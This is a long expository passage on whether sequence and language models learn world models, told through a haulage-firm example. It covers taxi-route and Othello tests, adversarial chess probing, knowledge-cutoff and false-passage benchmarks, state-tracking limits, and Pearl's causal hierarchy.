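The language models played the card and matrix games under fixed rules. The haulage firm also needs a model that still works when conditions change, such as when a driver turns back halfway across the bridge. By 2024, researchers commonly checked a sequence model's world model by counting how often its predicted next move was legal and by training a probe to read the current state from its activations. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks that passed both checks but failed when they were forced off their planned route.

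### Legal moves and wrong maps

Vafa and colleagues study worlds that are deterministic finite automata. Such a world has a finite number of states, and fixed rules determine which tokens are allowed in each state and which state each token leads to. In a street map, for example, the states are intersections and the tokens are directions of travel. Vafa and colleagues prove that a network has recovered the whole automaton if it allows exactly the right tokens after every possible sequence.

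But a network can be right about nearly every next token without having recovered much of the automaton. Their example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns of 1,000 spaces, in which players may use any column that isn't full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

A small map around the bridge has the same problem. Suppose the lorry starts at the depot and the driver records only the direction of each move.

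| Place | Allowed moves |
|---|---|
| Depot | South, to the west end of the bridge |
| West end of the bridge | North, to the depot; east, over the bridge |
| East end of the bridge | North, to the market; west, over the bridge |
| Market | South, to the east end of the bridge |

A predictor that remembers only the last direction could predict "south" at the start and after "north", and "north" after anything else. All its predictions would be legal, even though it would keep no record of which side of the river the lorry is on.

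The Myhill-Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, shows what this check misses. In the smallest automaton that describes a set of sequences, any two different states have at least one continuation, or series of tokens, that is possible from one but not the other. That continuation may have to be several tokens long. For example, the depot and the market both allow only "south" as the next move, but "south, east" is possible only from the depot.

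Vafa and colleagues derive two tests from the theorem:

- *Sequence compression* takes two sequences that end in the same state and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. "South" and "south, east, west" both leave the lorry at the west end of the bridge, so the same moves should be possible afterwards.
- *Sequence distinction* takes two sequences that end in different states and looks at the continuations that separate them. Recall is the share of the truly separating continuations that also separate the states according to the network. Precision is the share of the network's separating continuations that really do separate them.

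The predictor that remembers only the last direction passes the compression test, because it predicts "north" after both sequences in the example. But it also makes identical predictions after "south, north", which ends at the depot, and "south, east, north", which ends at the market, so its recall on the distinction test is zero. A predictor that memorised whole routes could instead treat two routes to the same place as if they led to different places.

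Real networks give every token some probability, so the researchers usually count a token as allowed if its probability is above 1%.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

To test networks on a real map, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers from scratch to predict the next direction in routes through Manhattan. They generated the routes from the pickup and drop-off points of New York taxi rides and a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One training set contained shortest paths, another shortest paths after random changes to street lengths to imitate traffic, and the third random walks. Each sequence gave a start, a destination and directions such as "north" or "south-east".

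On trips between new pairs of places, all three networks gave valid routes 96 to 99% of the time. The network trained on shortest paths found the shortest path on 97% of trips. Almost every predicted turn was legal, and linear probes identified the current intersection 91 to 99% of the time.

The researchers then added detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with the legal turn it ranked lowest, while making sure the taxi could still reach its destination. The last five columns of the table give the share of trips that remained valid at each detour rate.

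| Training routes | Compression precision | Distinction recall | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

The shortest paths in the training data averaged about 38 turns. At a detour rate of 1% per turn, about 68% of trips of that length have no detour (0.99³⁸ ≈ 0.68). The network completed 66% of all trips at that rate, so by this rough calculation, a single detour nearly always made it fail.

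Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes. Their program kept the real intersections and added a false street only when a route required one. The map from the random-walk network contained many impossible streets, including one labelled "north-west" that ran east and others that would need flyovers. The researchers then added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors. The map from these routes looked much more like Manhattan, so random errors alone did not explain the network's mistakes.

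The random-walk network handled detours well even though it failed half of the compression tests. One reason may be that the compression test is very strict. It samples 30 continuations for each pair of routes and fails the pair if the network disallows a single turn in any of them. If those continuations contain 1,000 turns in total, a network that is inconsistent on one turn in 1,000, at random, will fail 63% of pairs. A low compression score therefore shows that a network's map is inconsistent somewhere, but not how often a driver will encounter the inconsistency.

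### Random and purposeful sequences

The random-walk network was trained on 4.7 billion tokens and the shortest-path network on 120 million, but this difference is unlikely to explain the random-walk network's whole advantage on detours. The network trained on paths with traffic had 1.7 billion tokens and the same 1.5 billion parameters as the random-walk network, yet detours hurt it as much as they hurt the shortest-path network.

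The same contrast appeared in Othello. Othello-GPT, trained on random legal games, scored 0.98 for compression, while a network trained on championship games scored 0. When the researchers replaced 10% of moves with random legal ones, Othello-GPT still completed 97% of games without an illegal move, compared with 5% for the championship network. These results support the view that Othello-GPT tracks the board, even if it does so with many local rules.

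Random sequences may help because they reach each state in many different ways. Drivers going from the depot to the market have no reason to cross the bridge and turn straight back, so their routes never include "south, east, west". A driver who chose every move at random would start with those three moves one time in four. A network trained on random routes would therefore get many examples of which moves can follow them.

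Purposeful sequences also make it hard to distinguish impossible moves from bad ones. If no taxi ever turns into a certain street, the street may not exist, or it may be a slow way to go. This makes the compression and distinction tests somewhat unfair to a network trained on sensible drivers' routes, because the network may correctly give a legal but foolish turn less than a 1% chance. The detour test avoids the problem because it only checks whether the network's own choices remain legal and reach the destination. The haulage firm's records are likely to resemble the shortest paths, since lorries rarely take random routes.

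A detour changes the taxi's position but not the map. Closing a bridge changes the map, because "east" is no longer a legal move from the bridge's west end and a different automaton now describes the town. Even a network that had recovered the old automaton perfectly would keep routing lorries east across it unless its prompt contained evidence of the closure.

### What a network falls back on in a new task

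Another way to test a network is to see what it relies on when it learns something new. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called an inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to generalise in one way when a few examples would allow several. Despite its name, the probe examines the network's answers, not its activations.

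Suppose someone randomly labels each of the four places around the bridge 0 or 1, then trains the network on a few routes, each given the label of the place where it ends. A learner that already grouped routes by their final place would need only one example per place to label all other routes correctly. A learner that grouped them by their last direction would make mistakes, because routes ending in "north" can finish at either the depot or the market.

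The researchers repeat this with many small datasets. They measure how often a network trained on one of these datasets gives two new sequences the same label when the sequences end in the same state, and how often it gives them different labels when they end in different states. Both measures are necessary, because a network that gave every sequence the same label would get a perfect score on the first. They adjust the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is what an uninformative model would get.

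The Othello test used 100 datasets of 100 examples each. A trained transformer whose predicted moves were legal 99.9% of the time scored 0.70 on sequences that led to the same board and 0.62 on sequences that led to different boards. An untrained copy scored 0.71 and 0.84, respectively. Learning to predict Othello moves therefore did not make the network more likely to use the board in a new task.

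The network was worst at separating boards that allow the same next moves, scoring 0.46 on those pairs and 0.63 on pairs that allow different moves. When the researchers trained a network to output the whole board, it often gave a wrong board with the right set of legal moves. Such a network has merged states it should keep apart, because two boards can allow the same next moves and still lead to different games.

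But learning to predict Othello moves did help the network with another task. When trained to judge whether a board held more black or white discs, it reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a network that had not first learned to predict moves. Representing the squares well helps more with this task than with learning random labels, because only this task depends directly on what is on each square.

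### Orbits without gravity

The researchers' main example comes from astronomy. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet,

F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also applies to problems that Kepler's ellipses don't cover.

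Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of the planets' positions had an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it on 100 small datasets to predict simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A transformer that had learned Newton's mechanics should have made similar predictions for systems in similar states, but this one often made different predictions for them, and similar predictions for systems in very different states.

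They also trained it to predict the force. It did poorly on our solar system after learning from 1% of the true forces there. For a larger set of solar systems, they used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, to find the law implied by the network's predictions. It found a different formula in each of five samples. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. With a simple method that received the true state, symbolic regression found Newton's law in all five samples.

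Part of this test depends on a planet's mass, which is hard to infer from its orbit. The mass affects the force on the planet but has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun. To reduce this problem, the researchers added two known forces from every test system to the training data. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and the implied law was still wrong.

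Even so, the network didn't need to represent force to get excellent results in training. It could fit an ellipse to the positions already observed and continue it, which is closer to Kepler's method. The experiment shows that predicting orbits accurately doesn't guarantee that a model represents the forces behind them, but it leaves open whether a transformer can learn about forces.

### Searching for illegal chess moves

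Ordinary test games may never include the positions where a network fails. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) search for such positions in chess. They call a network "sound" if it chooses a legal move after every legal sequence of moves, so a single counterexample proves it unsound.

The adversary plays white and makes only legal moves. It checks the network's probabilities for black's reply to each possible move, then plays the move most likely to lead to an illegal reply. It succeeds if the network makes an illegal move or wrongly signals that the game is over.

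Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 networks with 86 million parameters each, using six sets of games and four training objectives. They began each attack after one of 1,000 ten-move openings from the network's own training games. The table gives the results for networks trained only to predict the next token. The last two columns show how often a network broke the rules at some point in a game.

| Training games | Legal moves in new games | Broke rules against random moves | Broke rules against adversary |
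|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.34% | 95% | 100% |
| 2 million random | 99.14% | 85% | 99.9% |
| 10 million random | 99.86% | 67% | 99% |
| 500,000 high-quality | 96.40% | 82% | 100% |
| 8 million played by chess engines | 99.77% | 15% | 64% |
| 16 million human games from Lichess | 99.85% | 11% | 48% |

The networks trained on 10 million random games and on the Lichess games did almost equally well on new games, but the adversary succeeded twice as often against the network trained on random games. This seems to contradict the advantage of random data in the taxi and Othello experiments. But much of the Lichess network's apparent reliability came from starting in familiar positions. Using a version of the attack that considers only the most likely illegal reply, the adversary succeeded against it in about 39% of games after familiar openings, 67% after 20 random moves and 86% after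 60. The same attack succeeded in 97% of games against the network trained on 10 million random games, starting from that network's own openings. The results therefore show that purposeful training can make a chess network look safer than it is, although they don't show that random training makes one safer.

Some failures occurred simply because the game ran longer than any in training. No training game was longer than 150 moves, and many networks became very unreliable past that length. But the adversary often succeeded much sooner. Against the network trained on 10 million random games, its attacks lasted an average of 52 moves after the opening. The adversary can inspect the network's probabilities and choose moves to exploit them, so its success rates don't predict how often the network would fail in ordinary play.

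Balogh and Jelasity also used probes to test whether the networks rely on an internal representation of the board to choose moves. One adversary was designed to make a probe misread the board as badly as possible. Against the network trained on 10 million random games, it succeeded 54% of the time, less often than random moves did. Training a network and its probe together made most of the probes almost perfect but hardly reduced the number of rule violations. The researchers conclude that the decoded board plays no causal role in most of their networks' predictions.

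That conclusion seems to conflict with Karvonen's activation edits, which removed a piece from a chess network's internal board and usually stopped the network from outputting moves for that piece. But Balogh and Jelasity's probes read only the final layer, which may contain information left over from earlier processing. Balogh and Jelasity also relied on attacks and on comparing gradients, which show how changing the activations would affect each prediction, and did not edit the board and observe the network's next move. Their evidence counts against the boards their probes decoded, but an earlier layer could still contain a board that affects the network's moves.

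### Replies and attempted repairs

Most of these networks are small and learned a single task from scratch, so general language models may do better. Researchers have tested this only lightly. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues gave eight language models puzzles about three people sitting in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a complete set of clues. But it often judged a further statement possible after one set of clues and impossible after an equivalent set, so its compression score was only 0.21.

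This test was also strict, since a model failed a pair if its answers disagreed on any of up to five statements. A model that judged each statement correctly 85% of the time, with independent errors, would give conflicting answers on 25.5% of statements and pass only 0.745⁵ = 23% of pairs with five statements. GPT-4's score may reflect frequent reasoning errors rather than a lasting confusion about the seats.

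In 2025, Vafa and colleagues tried a small version of the force experiment on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, the prompt listed 450 positions and gave the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions were poor. Newton's law was almost certainly in their training data, so the difficulty was recognising that it applied. Developers have since replaced the models in both experiments.

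Another reply is that failure under change shows that a network's world model is incoherent, not that the network lacks one. The evidence supports this for several networks. The random-walk network distinguished different states almost perfectly but did not treat equivalent routes alike, and learning to predict Othello moves helped a network count discs. Li and colleagues' definition allows for a local world model, which is accurate only in some states. The firm could rely on such a model for familiar routes, as long as it knew which routes were unfamiliar.

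Better training may repair some of the faults. In the chess experiments, Balogh and Jelasity trained some networks to predict all the legal moves in a position instead of only the move played. These networks usually lasted longer, but the adversary still beat them in most games. The method also requires listing every allowed move, which is easy in chess but much harder in haulage.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, tested a fix for the orbit network. They argue that the original network lacked a good map of space. It received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, with nothing to indicate which tokens stood for neighbouring positions. Even after training, a linear readout of the tokens' vectors recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, and errors in distance carry over into any calculation of force.

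Liu and colleagues gave their network continuous coordinates instead and added noise to the training inputs, so that it learned to tolerate small errors in its own predictions. The network then fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had. When they also limited its attention to the most recent positions, they report that it developed representations of Newtonian force. In Newton's mechanics, the last two positions are enough to predict the next one if the time steps are small, whereas a network with a long history can fit an ellipse instead. The fix worked on simulated planets orbiting a fixed sun, and it relied on the researchers already knowing that a short history was enough.

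*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) also reports better results on the Manhattan taxi data. Networks trained to predict several tokens at once scored higher for compression, and the paper's second technique raised that score further without making the network worse at distinguishing states.

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* proposes training a transformer to predict its own next internal state, which doesn't require anyone to know the rules of the world in advance. The extra task pushes the transformer to summarise the past in one place, and the paper reports more compact representations than ordinary next-token training produces. The paper also proves that such a summary is sufficient for predicting the future, but the proof doesn't require routes that lead to the same place to have the same summary.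 A network that stored every turn of a lorry's journey could have a sufficient summary and still represent two routes to the same bridge as if they ended in different places.

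## Following a state that keeps changing

Even if the haulage firm's model had a perfect map of the roads, the map would not show whether the bridge is open today. The bridge may have opened or closed between the end of the model's training and the start of the task, or during the task itself. If it happened during the task, a driver may have reported the change, or it may have gone unreported. A model can handle one of these cases well and fail at the others.

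### How a report ages

Suppose that an open bridge closes with probability 0.01 each day and a closed one reopens with probability 0.09. In the long run it is then closed one day in ten, since 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.09) = 0.1. If the chance that it is closed today is p, the chance tomorrow is

0.91p + 0.01(1 − p) = 0.01 + 0.9p.

Every day, the chance moves a tenth of the way back towards 0.1. If a driver reports a closure and no later message carries any information about the bridge, the chance that it is still closed after k days is

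0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9ᵏ.

This gives a probability of closure of 0.91 after one day, 0.53 after a week and 0.14 after thirty days. If a closed bridge still delays a lorry by five hours and the detour adds one hour, the detour is better as long as the probability of closure is above 0.2. The firm should therefore use the detour for 20 days and go back to the bridge on day 21, even if nobody has reported that it is open.

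A good model must therefore represent the age of its evidence and how fast the state changes, as well as the content of the evidence. If the daily probabilities of closing and reopening were 0.05 and 0.45, the bridge would still be closed one day in ten, but a week-old report of a closure would leave only an 11% chance that the bridge is closed now.

A lack of reports can also be evidence. In the earlier variation, drivers mention the bridge on 60% of the days when it is closed and 2% of the days when it is open, independently from day to day. A week without a mention would then reduce the chance of a closure to about 1%, instead of 53%.

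Judging the age of a report also requires today's date. If the prompt doesn't give it, a model has to guess, and the facts it recalls are a poor guide. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested small OLMo 2 models on 18 recurring facts, each phrased three ways, and concluded that the recency of their answers does not cleanly encode a current year.

### Facts that changed after training

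A model's training data also ages. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) lists a reported knowledge cutoff of September 2024 for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Without newer information in its prompt, the model was eleven months out of date at release.

Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, tested six models on who held a post or owned a company in a given year. The models' training data ended between September 2022 and June 2024. Llama-2, which had the earliest cutoff, named Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024, although Josh Shapiro had replaced him in 2023. Other wrong answers named someone who had never held the post.

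The researchers then trained linear probes to distinguish facts that had changed since the cutoff from those that had not. On questions about years after the cutoff, the probes ranked a changed fact above an unchanged one 83 to 95% of the time. Methods based on the model's uncertainty did little better than chance, so an outdated answer can look as confident as a current one.

Elbadry and colleagues conclude that the activations encode whether a fact has changed since training. The activations can't encode this for an event the model has no information about, because training fixed the weights before the event happened. The probes may instead detect which facts were likely to change. For example, football clubs often replace their coaches, and a governor near the end of a final term will soon leave. This would still be useful, just as it is useful to know that a month-old closure has probably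 ended.

Sometimes a model has learned both the old answer and the new one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) measures how often models give the outdated name a higher score even though they can recover the current one. They may favour the outdated name because a person who held a post for years appears in more of the training text than a recent successor.

A developer can supply newer facts in the prompt, but the model may still answer from memory. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tested this with 3,629 questions about dated events. Without any help, the models correctly answered only 1.3 to 10.0% of questions about events after their cutoffs. A passage containing the right answer raised this to between 72 and 87%.

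They also gave the models passages containing a planted false answer. One prompt told the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge, and to give the answer it believed. Another, called Verify, told it to check whether the passage was reliable and then answer from the passage or decline to answer. The table shows the share of questions on which each model adopted the false answer.

| Model | Before cutoff, own judgement | Before cutoff, Verify | After cutoff, own judgement | After cutoff, Verify |
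|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 93.4% | 89.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | 88.8% | 76.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 94.1% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.0% | 91.2% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 80.5% | 94.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | not tested | not tested | 71.6% | 60.9% |

For events before the cutoff, the Verify prompt, which asked the models to check the passage, made them more likely to follow it, because the prompt also told them to answer from the passage. GPT-5.1's accuracy with true passages also fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, mostly because it declined to answer. A different prompt, which warned about misleading passages and put the model's own knowledge first, recovered 82.5 to 98.9% of the answers that Verify had displaced.

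The high rates after the cutoff are less worrying than they look, because a model that knows nothing about an event has little reason to reject a plausible account of it. Even a perfect reasoner would often accept a false one. The warning prompt that succeeded here would not help with the bridge. Lai and Huang's questions have fixed answers, such as whom Joe Biden nominated to a post in December 2020, so a model that already knows the answer should keep it. But if a driver reports that the bridge closed this morning, a model that trusts its training data will wrongly assume that the bridge is open, as it usually is.

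### Changes that the text reports

Even if the model trusts the messages and every change appears in them, it still has to combine them correctly. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) tested this with short stories about tidying a room. In one, Sophia puts a key into a basket, notices a photo there, moves the key to a box and then moves the photo to a bag. The question is where the key ends up.

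Forty-eight people read the stories, with up to 40 seconds to read each one and 15 seconds to answer. They were right 75.3% of the time when they wrote the answer themselves and 79.3% when they chose between options. Their written answers fell from 87.2% correct for one object in one place to 65.0% for three objects moving among three places. How recently the story had mentioned the object made no significant difference.

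The researchers tested the language models by comparing the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect continuation. Accuracy in the Pythia family rose from 53.5% with 70 million parameters, close to chance, to 89.6% with 12 billion. The 410-million-parameter version matched people, and two models with about 70 billion parameters were nearly perfect at every level. Replacing the objects with invented words changed accuracy by at most three percentage points, so the models weren't just relying on familiar associations, such as keys belonging in boxes.

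The comparison with people needs some care because a transformer can attend to every word of the story as it answers, while people worked under time pressure. The example stories that Drożdż and Heilbron give also allow a shortcut. The last sentence that moves an object names its final place, so a reader can find that sentence and ignore the rest.

Language models seem to do something similar. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models a description of seven boxes, then instructions to add, remove or move objects, then the start of a sentence about one box's contents. They trained probes on the activations at the last token before the answer. In CodeLlama-13B, probes for whether an object was in the box in question reached almost 90% accuracy, where chance was 50%. Probes for where each mentioned object was, across all the boxes,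 stayed below 30%, where chance was 12%.

Tang and colleagues also looked for a running record at the earlier instructions and didn't find one. They conclude that the model gathers the relevant mentions once it has read which box the question is about, rather than updating the boxes' contents as it reads. One weakness of this method is that an instruction to remove an object attaches a tag that makes the model less likely to name that object, whichever box the question is about. The researchers used this to predict new kinds of mistakes, which the models then made.

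Looking up the latest mention of the bridge works well, since each report of a closure or reopening replaces the one before. It won't work if the model must first learn how the places in the prompt are connected.

### A map learned from the prompt

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, gave models an unfamiliar world to learn. They assigned unrelated words to the places on a 4 × 4 or 5 × 5 grid and listed the words along a random walk through it. In other tests, the places formed a line of 16 or 25, and the prompt listed pairs of neighbours. The researchers tested Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion.

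With enough examples, words for neighbouring places generally came to have similar activations, and the distances between activations reflected the layout. When the sequence was part of their own unfinished reply, the models could use this layout to reliably continue with a word for a neighbouring place. They struggled when the same sequence was in the user's message and they had to start a new reply, even though their activations represented the layout about equally well in both conditions.

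A second task tested whether the models could apply a rule to the layout. After the walk, the prompt listed up to ten pairs of words linked by a rule, such as "two places down", and the models had to give the partner of a new word. On the 4 × 4 grid, the open models scored about 40% for both "two places down" and "one place down". Picking a neighbour at random would score 33% on the one-step rule but wouldn't help with the two-step rule, so the 40% there shows some use of the layout.

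When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some models scored above 75%, so they could learn the rule once they had the map. Lepori and colleagues call the learned representations largely "inert", meaning the model encodes them but does not use them for the task. In the second task, however, the activations for words in the example pairs represented the layout less well than the activations for words in the walk, so part of the map was already missing where the model had to use it.

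The researchers also tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and two Gemini 2.5 models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Some of these did much better on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models were nearly perfect when the prompt gave the coordinates. Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes did better without written reasoning. Developers have since released stronger models, but the haulage firm would still be wise to give its model a list of road connections instead of expecting it to work them out from old routes.

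### Long chains and a fixed number of layers

Some changes are hard to follow even when the text states every one and the map is simple. Suppose five of the firm's lorries each pull a trailer, and drivers report only swaps, such as "lorry 2 has swapped trailers with lorry 5". No message after the start mentions the trailer with the medicines, so the model can't look up its latest position. Where each swap leaves that trailer depends on all the swaps before it.

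A transformer has to do this with a fixed number of layers, however many messages there are. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that a circuit of fixed depth, built from threshold gates, can simulate any such transformer whose numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. A threshold gate checks whether at least, or at most, a given number of its inputs are 1. Longer inputs may make the circuit wider but never deeper. The problems that such circuits can solve form the class TC⁰.

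Tracking swaps among five or more objects is one of the hardest problems in a class called NC¹, whose circuits can become deeper as the input grows. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains that any other state-tracking problem in this class can be converted into it. Most complexity theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different. If they are, no transformer of this kind can correctly follow the five trailers through message histories of every length in a single pass. With only two trailers, it is enough to check whether the number of swaps is odd or even.

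The theorem concerns inputs of unlimited length, but the firm's messages are finite. A network could combine the first swap with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, then combine the results in pairs the same way. Ten such rounds would cover 1,024 swaps. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* found that transformers trained on swapping problems can learn methods of this kind, so the theorem doesn't explain why a large model fails after a few swaps.

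*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) extends the same limit to common versions of state-space models, the main alternative to transformers. These models update an internal state at each token. The paper also describes a modified version that can track swaps with a single layer.

### Writing the steps down

Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem doesn't cover a model that reads its own output. Each token the model writes goes back through all the layers, so the model can write down the trailers' positions after one swap and start the next from there. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that written steps are enough to track swaps among five objects. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that problems of this kind can be solved if the number of steps grows in proportion to the input's length,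 while logarithmic growth adds little power. The paper suggests that proportional growth may be necessary, but doesn't prove it. The proofs that written steps are enough show only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

In practice, writing out intermediate steps can greatly improve a model's accuracy. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, Lee (2026) asked a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to combine rearrangements of five items. Without written steps, it combined two rearrangements correctly in only 3 of 100 cases, and its errors usually came from copying the latest one. Writing out the steps raised this to 96 of 100. The model then made no mistakes in the tests with 8, 16 and 32 rearrangements, but got every step right in only one of four tests with 256.

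Lee also gave ten newer models documents in which five people swap rooms 1,000 times. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all five documents by reasoning, while four models solved none. Sonnet's median reasoning length grew from 3,092 tokens for 100 swaps to 27,661 for 1,000, or about 30 tokens per swap in both cases. This fits the suggestion that the number of steps may have to grow in proportion to the length of the input.

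The content of the steps matters as well as their number. In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), accuracy fell when the steps no longer recorded the current input and the remaining operations.

Updates other than swaps also cause trouble. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts updates into four kinds and tests them with up to 64,000 changes. The last column gives the results for Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

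| Update | Example from the firm | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| Set once | A lorry's registration number | Strong |
| Replaced by a new value | The bridge closes, then opens | Strong |
| Changed from its present value | A driver loads five more pallets | Fall to chance at 10,000 to 64,000 tokens |
| Exchanged with another variable | Two lorries swap trailers | Fall to chance at 10,000 to 64,000 tokens |

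The fixed-depth limit does not cause the failure on running totals, because the paper proves that an idealised transformer can handle every update of that kind at any length. The cause must lie in what these models have learned or in how precisely they compute.

The firm could avoid long chains of reasoning by having the model read one message at a time and letting an ordinary program keep the record. Lee tried this with seven of the models, and all of them solved every room-swap document. But those documents used one fixed sentence pattern, and a simple text-matching program could read them just as well. Drivers' messages are probably more like comments from real issue trackers. On 500 of those comments, a smaller model trained for the purpose identified the recorded value 68.8% of the time, compared with 61.0% for guessing from how common each value was.

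A program that stores the state perfectly also preserves every reading error. In one of Lee's tests, a model misread event 278 of 43,687, and the recorded state was wrong from then on. A missed report about the bridge would cause a shorter-lived error, because the next correct report, or a fresh look at the bridge, would correct the record.

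## Whether watching can teach the effects of acting

The haulage firm's model could read every message correctly, keep a perfect record of past trips and still give bad advice about routes. A human dispatcher chose the routes for those trips, and the firm wants to know what will happen when the model chooses them instead.

### Seeing a route and imposing one

Suppose the dispatcher can see the bridge but never mentions it in her messages. She sends lorries the long way on 90% of the days when the bridge is closed and on 10% of the days when it is open. The chance that a lorry arrives late depends on both the route and the bridge. This version of the example uses new figures:

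| Route | Bridge closed (1 day in 10) | Bridge open (9 days in 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Long way | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Short way, over the bridge | 0.90 | 0.12 |

Lorries go the long way on 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of days, and the bridge is closed on half of those days. The logs therefore show that

P(late | long) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.325.

The bridge is closed on only 1.2% of the days when lorries go the short way, which gives P(late | short) = 0.13. Anyone who reads only the logs will think the long way is much worse.

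Now suppose a manager orders every lorry to take the same route, whatever the state of the bridge. The bridge is still closed one day in ten, so

P(late | do(long)) = 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.185,

P(late | do(short)) = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.12 = 0.198.

The long way is now slightly better. It looked worse in the logs because the dispatcher mostly used it on bad days. The state of the bridge is a confounder because it affects both her choice and the result.

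The logs give P(Y | X = x), but the manager needs P(Y | do(X = x)), the probability of Y when someone sets X to x. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define the second quantity with a structural causal model, a set of rules that each compute one variable from other variables and outside influences. To calculate the effect of do(X = x), they replace the rule for X with the constant x and leave every other rule unchanged. The manager's order replaces the dispatcher's rule for choosing a route in the same way.

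An invented medical example in the same chapter has a larger reversal. Of the patients who take a drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. Yet only 25% would survive if everyone took it, and 40% would survive if nobody did. The drug helps people with a natural resistance to the disease and harms everyone else. Doctors prescribe it mainly for high blood pressure, which only resistant people have in this population.

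### Why longer logs don't settle the question

If the logs recorded whether the bridge was open, the firm could compare the routes separately on open and closed days, then weight the results by how often each kind of day occurs. Without that record, two very different worlds could produce the same logs.

One is the world in the table. In the other, the bridge never closes, and the dispatcher picks the long road by lottery on 18% of days. The long road itself causes more delays there, and 32.5% of the lorries that take it arrive late, compared with 13% on the short road. Each combination of route and lateness is equally common in both worlds, so a sequence model trained on either set of logs would learn the same predictions. But ordering every lorry to take the long road would make 18.5% late in the first world and 32.5% in the second.

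Without assumptions about how the dispatcher chose, the logs show only that the lateness rate under such an order would be between 5.9% and 87.9%. The range is wide because 82% of the lorries went the short way, and nobody knows whether they would have been late on the long one.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove a general version of this result, the causal hierarchy theorem. It concerns three layers of questions, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguished:

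- *Association* asks how often lorries on the long way are late.
- *Intervention* asks how often they would be late if the firm imposed that route.
- *Counterfactuals* ask whether a particular lorry that was late on the short way would have been on time by the long way.

The theorem holds that, for almost every structural causal model, complete knowledge of one layer leaves some questions in the layers above it unanswered. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. There are no exceptions between association and intervention. For every causal model, another one gives the same observational probabilities but a different answer about some intervention. Neither more data of the same kind nor a larger network can remove this ambiguity.

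People can still draw causal conclusions from observations under the theorem if they add assumptions. According to *3 layer causal hierarchy*, a short note on Pearl's scheme, the probability of an outcome after an intervention can come from a randomised trial or from a calculation with a causal Bayesian network, which combines a diagram of what influences what with probabilities. The firm could run a trial by tossing a coin for the route each morning. It could also calculate the probability from observations if it recorded the bridge's state and assumed that nothing else affects both the choice of route and the arrival time.

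How far the theorem limits a language model depends on what its text reports. Logs of the dispatcher's choices are purely observational, but a report of the coin-toss trial would contain the results of interventions. A message explaining that she took the long way because the bridge was shut would supply one of the missing assumptions. (Theorems that recover a causal model from an agent's behaviour start with an agent that already acts well, so they don't explain how it could learn to do so from logs.)

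### Mistaking a choice for evidence

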